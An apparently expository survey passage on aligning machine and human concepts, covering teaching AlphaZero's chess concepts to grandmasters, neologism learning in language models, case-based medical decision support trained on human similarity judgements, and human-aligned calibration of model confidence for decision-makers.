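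One reply is that a system can keep its own conclusions and express them in human concepts. Physicians could understand MAI-DxO's diagnoses even when they had not thought of them. Evidence from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, is also encouraging. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. A system can therefore surpass people and still share many of their concepts.

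The reply works better for a system's conclusions than for its explanations. A doctor can check a conclusion against what happens to the patient, but an explanation may not describe how the system reached that conclusion. Kim describes a 2018 experiment on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. When researchers randomised a trained model's internal numbers, its predictions became meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same. Kim blames such failures on the assumption that machines use the same concepts as people.

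Translation also fails when the system's conclusion depends on a distinction that people do not draw. In the example of the two diseases, the system could name the right drug for each patient, but no existing diagnosis would explain why two apparently identical patients needed different drugs. Doctors would have to learn the new distinction.

### Concepts that people lack

Sotala's *Concept Safety* posts discuss what could happen to human rules when a machine acquires concepts that people lack. In one example, the inhabitants of a flat world have drawn a rectangle and forbidden anyone to enter it. If they discover that their world also has height, the old rule does not settle whether someone may pass over the rectangle. The invention of aeroplanes raised a similar question about land, and courts and legislators eventually decided that ownership extended only to a limited height. An AI system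 told to stay inside a box might learn physics in which "inside" no longer has its everyday meaning.

Sotala tentatively suggests that a system should revise an old concept in whatever way best serves the values it already has. A physicist who learns that location is not a basic property in quantum mechanics still does not step out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would be just as harmful. But existing values may not settle the question, since some landowners presumably cared more about controlling the air above their land than about other people's convenience. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has worked on the related problem of "concept extrapolation". AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers whether a concept has only one correct extension and whether such extrapolation is possible at all.

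If people could learn the machine's new concepts, they could decide for themselves how their rules should apply. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

The researchers first had to find concepts in AlphaZero without knowing what to look for. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared its internal numbers for positions on the chosen line, z⁺, with those for positions on a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

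v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. These weights represent something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Fewer than 2% of these candidates passed both tests of whether they were worth teaching. In the first test, for each candidate concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining concept better than patterns from human games could, and rejected 27.1% of those remaining.

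Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any names or explanations. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
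| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which chess players usually consider a bad trade. The sacrifice left White better off because Black's pawn had advanced; otherwise, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

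Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The average amounts to a net gain of 11 puzzles, and with these counts of gains and losses, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, which still suggests a real improvement but makes it much less certain.

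The study also does not show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters. Giving some grandmasters solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the players had learned the concepts or were just looking for stranger moves.

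Chess is also an unusually favourable setting, because AlphaZero's strength makes its moves a reasonable standard and the learners were among the best in the world at finding patterns in examples. Doctors who learned from a diagnostic system would need a test based on patients' outcomes, because if they agreed with the system more often, they could be copying its mistakes.

Most learners would probably need explanations as well as examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "ultra-strong" if it explains what it has learned well enough to measurably improve people's performance. It proposes testing whether people can then solve problems they could not solve before. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a possible conversation in which a model gives a person examples of its concept and quizzes them to find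 gaps in their understanding. The test is whether the person can recognise the concept in new cases.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. Participants trained on electrical circuits, then applied the strategy to two related kinds of problem. Some learned from examples alone, some also had explanations from a language model, and others had short explanations by an expert. The language model's explanations were not yet enough to teach the strategy, and automatic ratings of their quality were a poor guide to how much people learned.

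### New words for people and machines

The grandmasters learned the concepts without names for them, but names would make the concepts easier to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines misunderstand. They accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word also combines easily with others, as in "houseboat".

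Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, which resembles the natural convergence Sotala considered. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models' concepts may become more like ours as the models approach human ability, but less like ours once they surpass it. AlphaZero gives some support to both sides, since it developed many human chess concepts and apparently some that even champions lacked.

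A new word can also prevent a false sense of understanding. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive reviews and call it "sentiment", they may assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them to check whether it does.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, so that a request using it would produce a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They used 2,100 training examples for each of seven concepts, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong answers. On new questions, the words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

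The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the request with the model's description. The descriptions worked almost as well on average, at 83%, but some left out a great deal. One new word made the model overuse "like" as much as the training examples did, but the model's description of it produced only 32% of the effect.

Some of the model's definitions would mislead a person. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it listed "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for such words, since an ordinary English word can affect models in a way that no English speaker would expect.

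People already had the seven concepts in this test. The results show that people can give a model a new word for a human concept, and that the model can often describe it usefully. Finding out whether people could learn an unfamiliar machine concept from such a word would require a test like the one with the grandmasters.

### Repairing a mismatch during the work

Many mismatches involve ordinary words whose meaning depends on the task, so nobody can settle every meaning in training. In an example from Subramonyam and colleagues, a person asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and less text, but the system adds bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours and leave the text unchanged.

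*Alignment Games* describes a way for people and AI systems to find and repair such differences while they work. It represents each side's interpretation as a "frame", which contains the attributes that seem relevant, such as colour and amount of text, and a preferred value for each. The frame also records how the attributes depend on each other, which limits apply, what matters most and what kind of thing the poster is. Two frames are misaligned if they differ in a way that matters to the task.

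A "game" begins when something suggests a mismatch, such as a disappointing poster. One side makes a "move" to diagnose or repair it, the other responds, and both update their frames and check the result. There are three kinds of move:

- **Changing the information.** The person might add that children will see the poster from across a school hallway.
- **Changing the reasoning.** The person might suggest thinking of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.
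- **Changing the frame directly.** The person might add "amount of text" as an attribute, or put readability above novelty.

Subramonyam and colleagues apply this to an existing tool that writes quiz questions from textbooks. An evaluation of the tool had found that the AI sometimes had trouble identifying what to focus on. In their proposed fix, the system shows the teacher which attributes it uses to judge importance, such as how often a term appears. The teacher removes that attribute and asks what a student would need to understand to apply energy transfer to a new problem. The system then suggests new attributes, including causal relations, and the teacher gives these more weight before the system writes another question.

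The two sides do not have to end up with identical frames, and either may revise its own. This suits cultural differences, where neither side is wrong, and it could help a doctor and a patient discover that they mean different things by "flu". The system also shows its interpretation, so the person has less to guess.

This is still a proposal. Subramonyam and colleagues reinterpreted problems that users of three existing tools had reported, and they say the mismatches they inferred may not have caused those problems. They have not yet tested whether the method takes less effort than ordinary prompting. The frame that a system displays is only a working summary for the user and, unlike the values in a concept bottleneck model, may not reflect what happens inside the model.

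A game can also end with the user and the system agreeing on a mistake. A recruiter might "repair" a system's concept of a trustworthy applicant until it matches the recruiter's prejudice, and a doctor might overrule a system's correct distinction. Subramonyam and colleagues say their method should not make individual users responsible for fairness or safety. Developers would therefore have to decide which concepts users may change freely and which changes need outside evidence.

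## Supporting decisions with cases people find similar

A doctor who is unsure about a scan can look for earlier patients whose scans looked similar and whose diagnoses are known. Case-based decision support automates this search. The system encodes the new scan, finds the stored scans with the nearest representations, and shows them to the doctor, usually with their diagnoses. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, describes this as especially helpful for rare or complex conditions. The doctor still makes the decision, and can do so by comparing scans without knowing how the model works.

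The comparison is useful only if the model's similarity scores agree with the doctor's judgement of which scans are alike. Training on labels alone does not ensure this, so a classifier's nearest match may have the right diagnosis but look nothing like the patient's scan.

*Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (Kabus, Hindel et al., 2026) measured this mismatch for a rare genetic disease that causes chronic wounds. For each of 513 triplets of photographs, a dermatologist judged which of two wounds the third resembled more. Six existing image models agreed with the dermatologist between 50% and 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers' own system, which they adapted to 53 wound photographs and their written descriptions, agreed 73.5% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, because they compared different settings on the same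 judgements. With only one dermatologist, it is also unclear how often a second expert would have agreed.

### Training one representation for both jobs

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained a single representation both to classify images and to match people's sense of similarity. It would have been simpler to use one model for the prediction and another, trained only on similarity judgements, to find examples that look right, but those examples would have no connection with how the first model reached its prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore regard showing them as a way to persuade people of the prediction rather than justify it.

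Their training data included triplets in which a person saw a reference image r and chose which of two others looked more like it. If a is the chosen image, b the rejected one and d the distance between two representations, the loss is

loss = λ · Σ −log q(y) + (1 − λ) · Σ max(0, d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1)

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over the labelled images. The second is over the triplets, and a triplet adds nothing to the loss once the chosen image is closer to the reference than the rejected image by at least 1. The weight λ balances the two sums. When λ is 1, the model is an ordinary classifier, and when λ is 0, it learns only similarity and cannot predict a label. Liu and colleagues used 0.5, and in their simulations 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar results.

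Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct diagnosis of an X-ray, so the classification loss is 0.11. In a triplet, the chosen X-ray is at distance 2.0 from the reference and the rejected one is at 1.5, so the triplet loss is 1.5. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.80, nearly all of it from the triplet. If training moves the chosen X-ray to 1.0 and the rejected one to 2.0, the triplet loss drops to zero and the total falls to 0.05.

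The two parts conflict when someone finds an X-ray showing pneumonia more similar to a healthy X-ray than to another case of pneumonia. Liu and colleagues removed these triplets, which made up 16% of the judgements in a task with butterflies and moths and 21% in a task with chest X-rays. A conflict can arise only when the two candidates have different labels, which would be true of about half the triplets if the candidates were drawn at random from two equal classes. On that assumption, when only one of the candidate X-rays had the matching diagnosis, lay people picked the other about 41% of the time, so their judgements of similarity contained little information about pneumonia. *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)* (Codella, 2018), an earlier project on melanoma, avoided the conflict by having non-experts group similar images within each disease.

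A doctor may need to see a healthy scan that people could mistake for pneumonia, but removing the triplets discards the judgements that identify such scans. For butterflies and moths, filtering also lowered the model's accuracy in predicting new human judgements from 76% to 71%. In simulations, however, filtering led to better decisions.

### Justifying, informing and persuading

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing examples from the same representation:

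- **Justification** shows the prediction and the nearest case with the predicted label.
- **Neutral support** hides the prediction and shows the nearest case from each class.
- **Persuasion** shows the nearest case with the predicted label beside the *furthest* case from the other class, which makes the predicted label look like the obvious choice.

They used persuasion only to test how well the representation captured people's sense of similarity. They advise against using it in practice because people would probably rely on the model too much.

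A simulation shows how powerful this kind of support can be. The researchers generated 2,000 pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size. Tail length and texture also vary but are unrelated to species. A simulated person judged similarity by a weighted distance over the four features and always chose the species of the example that looked closer. The researchers changed the weights to control how reliable these similarity judgements were. They measured reliability by how often the simulated person would name the right species by matching an insect to the most similar one whose species was already known. The table shows the simulated person's accuracy with each kind of support.

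| Accuracy of own similarity judgements | Ordinary classifier, neutral | Combined training, neutral | Combined training, persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| 83% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 92% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the simulated person judges similarity only by tails and texture, which are unrelated to the insect's species. Neutral examples still led to 76% accuracy, about the same as with an ordinary classifier, and persuasive examples led to 100%. The model could predict both the species and what the simulated person would find similar, so it could always pair an insect of the right species with a matching tail and one of the wrong species with a very different tail. The person then gave the right answer every time by comparing tails.

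The simulated person's answers were right only because the classifier's predictions were right. If the classifier had predicted the wrong species, the same method would have picked a close match from the wrong species and a poor match from the right one, and the simulated person would have accepted the wrong prediction. People who always follow a model that is right 97% of the time will also be right 97% of the time, but they will catch none of its mistakes. Counting only correct answers could therefore make persuasion look like the best form of support.

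The persuasive examples came from the same representation as the prediction, so whether examples justify a prediction also depends on the rule for choosing them. Neutral support shows a doctor the same cases whichever diagnosis the model favours, while under persuasion a different prediction would change both cases. The examples used for justification also depend on the prediction, but the doctor can still object to them. If even the nearest case with the predicted diagnosis looks unlike the patient's scan, that may indicate a problem.

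Yet a model can often retrieve a similar-looking case even when its prediction is wrong. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 lay people to judge a model's readings of handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Each reading appeared with three examples of the predicted numeral, either the nearest by the model's measure or typical ones. On a five-point scale of correctness, people rated wrong readings 2.83 on average with the nearest examples and 2.49 with typical ones. Correct readings scored almost the same in both groups (4.35 and 4.33). Typical examples therefore helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct readings, which suggests that the closest match is not always the fairest justification for a prediction.

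### Two studies with lay people

Liu and colleagues then tested their representation with real people, none of whom saw the model's prediction. For the butterfly task, 80 people supplied 4,000 triplets about 200 photographs, and 30 others classified test images under each condition. For the X-ray task, 100 people supplied 2,000 triplets about a set of 3,166 images, half of them showing pneumonia. The participants had no medical training but received brief instructions on reading an X-ray. The table shows how often people chose the right class.

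| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Combined training, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Combined training, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. With neutral support, combined training beat the ordinary classifier's examples by 34.8 percentage points for butterflies and moths and by 15.3 for X-rays. It beat random examples by 17.8 and 13.2 points, the figures in the paper's abstract. Random examples are the tougher baseline because the ordinary classifier's examples were no better than random ones for X-rays and made people much worse than random ones did at telling butterflies from moths, even though the classifier itself was right 97.5% of the time.

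It is less certain that the new examples helped because they looked more similar. When people compared the two systems' nearest examples from the same class, they preferred those from combined training only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result could easily be chance. If people classify an image by choosing the more similar example, much of the gain must have come from the example of the *other* class, which these comparisons did not cover. The evidence that the X-ray model learned people's sense of similarity is inconsistent. A table in the appendix lists its accuracy in predicting their judgements as 56% to 60%, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 57% to 59%, but the accompanying text gives 72%.

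The simulated insects provide better evidence that the human judgements matter. Triplets derived from the labels alone, without similarity information, reduced the accuracy of neutral support from 90% to 72%. Triplets that conveyed nothing about the label, because both candidates belonged to the same species, raised it to 96%.

Neither study shows that people with examples do better than the model alone. The X-ray classifier was right about 97% of the time, far more often than the people it was helping. The reason to keep a person in charge is that they may catch the model's mistakes, but the model was wrong on so few test images that there was little chance to test this. Liu and colleagues see the work as a first step towards tests with experts, who might benefit less because they know more.

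### Tests with clinicians

Studies from 2025 suggest that seeing similar cases helps clinicians on average. In the largest, *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025), 36 radiologists each diagnosed eight MRI scans, four of them with a tool that found similar cases. They could use websites and other references throughout. Accuracy was 63.2% without the tool and 73.6% with it, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

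The paper also reports a larger gain, from 55.9% when radiologists used only other references to 70.6% when they used only the tool. This comparison favours the tool because the 55.9% leaves out cases where radiologists without it looked nothing up, mostly ones they recognised at once. They looked nothing up in 30% of cases without the tool, but in only 8% when it was available.

The benefit was uneven. Accuracy fell for 5 of the 36 radiologists and on 9 of the 48 scans. On three scans it dropped from 67% to zero, although only three radiologists read each scan under each condition. Rumberger and colleagues warn that radiologists might mistake a retrieved case for strong evidence.

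Two smaller studies had mixed results. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four pathologists on 50 tissue slides, first unaided and then a month later with the five slides most similar to each one. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% in detecting the spread of breast cancer. All four became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy in detecting spread fell from 92% to 88%. No group read the slides twice without help, so practice may explain part of the gains.

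*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested two trainee radiologists on lung scans. The abstract reports a rise in accuracy from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the two figures come from different sets of patients. On the same 14 patients, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 46.4%, a gain of three correct answers out of 28, all from one trainee.

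These results support showing clinicians past cases, but they do not test Liu and colleagues' main idea, because none of the three systems learned from people's similarity judgements. Rumberger and colleagues trained theirs on diagnoses, Böttcher and colleagues used one trained to separate disease patterns, and Wang and colleagues matched slides to pathologists' reports. A direct test would give clinicians the same archive of cases and vary only whether the search system had learned from clinicians' similarity judgements.

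Such a test would also have to specify the kind of similarity, because two radiology reports can read almost alike but differ in the one finding that decides the treatment. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) adapted a language model to compare radiology reports by their clinical content. The adaptation raised the correlation between the model's scores and experts' counts of clinically significant errors from 0.21 to 0.34, but lowered its correlation with people's ratings of how similar two sentences were from 0.43 to 0.25.

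The cases where the system is wrong need separate attention, as research on another kind of supporting evidence, citations, shows. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with help from a system that cited medical sources, and their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points. When they thought the citations supported the system's answer, they were more likely to correct their own mistakes, but also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. A source could be about the right disease but lack the evidence needed to answer the question, just as a past case can resemble a patient's but have a different cause.

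Examples may be less persuasive than fluent text. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which some people saw similar images chosen to reinforce the AI's prediction, while others read an explanation by a language model. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, and that physicians were harder to mislead. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation, compared with 14.6% for a prediction without any explanation.

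## Matching a model's confidence to the decision-maker's confidence

A decision-support system usually shows the model's confidence with its prediction, such as a 60% probability that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Developers normally aim for calibration, which means that 60% of the shadows given a 60% probability turn out to be tumours. Yet people often struggle to use such numbers. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made better decisions with uncalibrated confidence than with calibrated confidence. The paper's proposed explanation is that a calibrated number can mislead even a sensible user, because the user also has their own opinion.

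Calibration is a weak requirement. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some datasets a model's confidence was much the same whether its answers were right or wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe a different problem, which can arise even when the model's confidence is informative.

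### A calibrated model and a sensible doctor

Suppose a doctor looks at a scan before seeing the model's confidence that a shadow on it is a tumour. The doctor's own confidence is either low or high, and the model's is either 0.4 or 0.6. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the shadow turns out to be a tumour in each.

| | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence high | Average |
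| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's confidence 0.4 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Model's confidence 0.6 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | |

The model is calibrated, and tumours are also more common when the doctor's confidence is high. But a tumour is less likely when both are confident of one than when only one of them is. This could happen if the doctor and the model both mistake old scars for tumours, so many of the scans on which both are confident show scars. When only the model is confident, it may be responding to a texture that the doctor cannot see, and when only the doctor is confident, the reason may be something in the patient's history.

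A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every combination of the two confidences. Write π(h, b) for the decision when the doctor's confidence is h and the model's is b, with 1 for "treat" and 0 for "don't treat". A policy is monotone if a rise in either confidence never changes the decision from "treat" to "don't treat":

π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person will follow a monotone policy. Someone who would treat a patient at 70% confidence should also treat at 80%, other things being equal. If every correct decision counts equally, the possible rules do this well:

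| Rule | Treats when | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | the doctor's confidence is high | 55% |
| Model alone | the model's confidence is 0.6 | 60% |
| Best monotone policy | at least one confidence is high | 70% |
| Best policy | exactly one confidence is high | 75% |

The best policy requires a confident doctor to treat when the model's probability is 40% and not to treat when it is 60%, which nobody who takes the numbers at face value would do. Averaging the doctor's and the model's probabilities does not help either. If the doctor's confidence is also calibrated, at 45% and 55%, the average exceeds 50% exactly when the model's probability is 60%, so averaging leads to the same decisions as following the model alone.

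The maximum alignment error measures how badly a pair of confidences can contradict each other. It is the largest fall in the probability of the outcome Y when neither confidence falls:

maximum alignment error = max [P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)], where h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In the example, the fall is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and it occurs at a model confidence of 0.6 when the doctor's confidence goes from low to high. Model confidence is human-aligned if there are no such falls. It is α-aligned if no fall exceeds α after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence.

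### The two theorems

The first theorem establishes that calibration is not enough. Let u(t, y) be the value of decision t when the outcome is y, with right decisions worth more than wrong ones. There are infinitely many decision problems in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the outcome becomes more likely as the person's confidence rises, but

E[u] under π < E[u] under π*

for every monotone policy π, where E[u] is the average value of the decisions and π* is the best policy.

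The proof depends on a threshold. "Treat" is the better decision when the probability of the outcome exceeds

c = F / (F + M)

Here F is the value lost by treating a healthy patient and M the value lost by missing a tumour, each compared with the right decision. If both mistakes are equally bad, c is 1/2. Suppose that, at one value of the model's confidence, the probability of a tumour is above c when the person's confidence is low and below c when it is high. A monotone policy can treat in both situations, in neither, or only when the person's confidence is high, and each option gives the wrong decision in at least one situation. Calibration does not rule out this problem, because it constrains only the average probability over the person's levels of confidence.

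A better model may not remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the model's confidence is the true probability given its input, because the person may know things that the input leaves out.

Misalignment leads to bad decisions only if the fall in probability crosses the threshold c. If missing a tumour were five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, c would be 1/6. The doctor should then treat in every situation except the one with a 10% probability. That policy is monotone, so the same alignment error of 0.4 would not make the decisions worse.

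The second theorem establishes that alignment is enough. If the model's confidence is α-aligned, some monotone policy π satisfies

E[u] under π* ≤ E[u] under π + α · (M + 3/2 · F)

When α is zero, the probability never falls as the confidences rise, so once it passes the threshold it stays above it, and the best policy is monotone. When α is small, a monotone policy may lead to treatment in some situations where the probability is below the threshold. Apart from the few cases set aside, the probability in these situations is at most α below the threshold, so a wrong decision is only slightly worse than the right one.

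If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, F and M are both 1 and the bracket equals 2.5. An α of 0.02 then limits the loss to 5 percentage points. With an α of 0.4, the limit is 100 points, the largest possible loss, while the actual loss in the example was 5. The guarantee is therefore informative only when alignment is nearly perfect. It also establishes only that a good monotone policy exists, and a person still has to find it.

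*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a related result without assuming that people follow monotone policies. If a fixed rule for combining two calibrated predictions is never less accurate than the worse of the two, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the predictions or following the more confident party can therefore be less accurate than either party alone. As in the example, this happens because a prediction that is calibrated on its own may not stay calibrated once the other party's prediction is known. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires data on how the two parties' predictions and the outcomes occur together.

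### Recalibrating for each level of confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use such data to correct the model's confidence through multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method to make predictions fairer. For example, a bank could assign everyone in a poor district the district's average probability of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the district but harm residents who are likely to repay. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a specified list, which could include those residents.

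For decision support, the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. The repair has five steps:

1. Collect past cases, and record for each one the doctor's confidence before seeing the model's number, the model's confidence and the outcome.
2. Divide the cases into a few groups by the doctor's confidence.
3. Within each group, order the cases by the model's confidence and cut them into bins of equal size.
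4. Calculate the share of each bin in which the outcome was true.
5. For a new case, ask for the doctor's confidence first, find the matching bin and show its share in place of the model's original number.

In the example, a doctor with low confidence would now see 10% or 80%, and one with high confidence would see 70% or 40%. The doctor can then follow a monotone policy of treating whenever the number exceeds 50%, which is right 75% of the time.

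In general, suppose the displayed number is within α/2 of the true probability at every level of the doctor's confidence. If one displayed number is no higher than a second, the true probability behind the first can exceed the true probability behind the second by at most α/2 + α/2 = α. The repaired confidence is therefore α-aligned, and it is also calibrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solved a harder version of this problem, in which one loan applicant can belong to many groups at once and correcting the predictions for one group can throw off those for another. Their algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are off, shifts them, and repeats until it finds no more. They also proved that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. Each scan belongs to only one level of the doctor's confidence, so a single pass through the bins is enough.

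The repair needs a lot of data. With four levels of confidence and five bins in each, the formula behind the guarantee requires about 6,700 past cases per level to keep the alignment error below 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. A hospital could pool cases from many doctors, but "high confidence" may mean different things to different doctors. The original problem would then return, because the displayed number would be right on average across doctors but possibly wrong for each of them.

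The repair also changes the doctor's role in the decision. The displayed number already reflects the doctor's confidence, so a doctor who then adjusts it towards their own opinion may count that opinion twice. If the repair works perfectly, the best decision depends on the displayed number alone, and software could make it once the doctor had stated a confidence level. The doctor's remaining role is to notice anything they cannot express by choosing one of a few confidence levels.

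### Four existing tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effects of misalignment in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had already collected. They used 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person stated their confidence, saw a second confidence value as advice, and then revised their own. The "AI" advice was actually a noisy average of the confidence of about 50 other people.

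People raised their confidence more when the advice was higher, whatever they had believed at first. This supports the assumption that people follow monotone policies. Advice improved people's predictions on all four tasks, but people with advice predicted better than the advice alone only on the cities task, which was the best aligned.

That pattern fits the theory, but four tasks that differ in many ways are weak evidence. The details also fit less well. On paintings, where the maximum alignment error was only 0.06, people who received the advice scored 4.7 points below the advice alone on a standard measure of how well confidence separates true cases from false ones. On incomes, where the error was 0.30, they scored 0.1 points below it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for caution because they did not vary alignment within any one task.

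### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant then guessed the colour of one card drawn from the pile and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 that it was red. After seeing the AI's confidence, the participant could revise the guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

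The game was designed so that the AI's confidence was calibrated. For each confidence value, it used two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and one with fewer by the same number. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, without changing the AI. For example, the AI might have 54% confidence in red for two piles, one with 40 red cards and one with 30. In the least aligned group, the game made black cards four times as likely to appear from the pile with 40 red cards, and red cards four times as likely to appear from the other. People would typically see about 7 red cards from the pile with 40 and about 15 from the pile with 30, so they would be more confident of red when red was less likely.

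Each of four groups had about 100 participants. The other 302 played under the least aligned conditions to supply data for the repair. The table shows the alignment errors, along with the calibration errors from the preprint by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025).

| Cards shown | AI's confidence | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
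| Exaggerate how the pile differs from the AI's number | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Disguise how the pile differs from the AI's number | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Disguise how the pile differs from the AI's number | Repaired | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The researchers measured how often people's final guess was right, meaning the more common colour in the pile. Among people whose first guess was wrong, the share who ended with the right colour was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned one. Among people whose first guess was right, that share was 1 and 2 percentage points lower in the better-aligned groups. The least aligned of the three groups with the original AI had the lowest calibration error, so better calibration did not produce the gains among people who started wrong.

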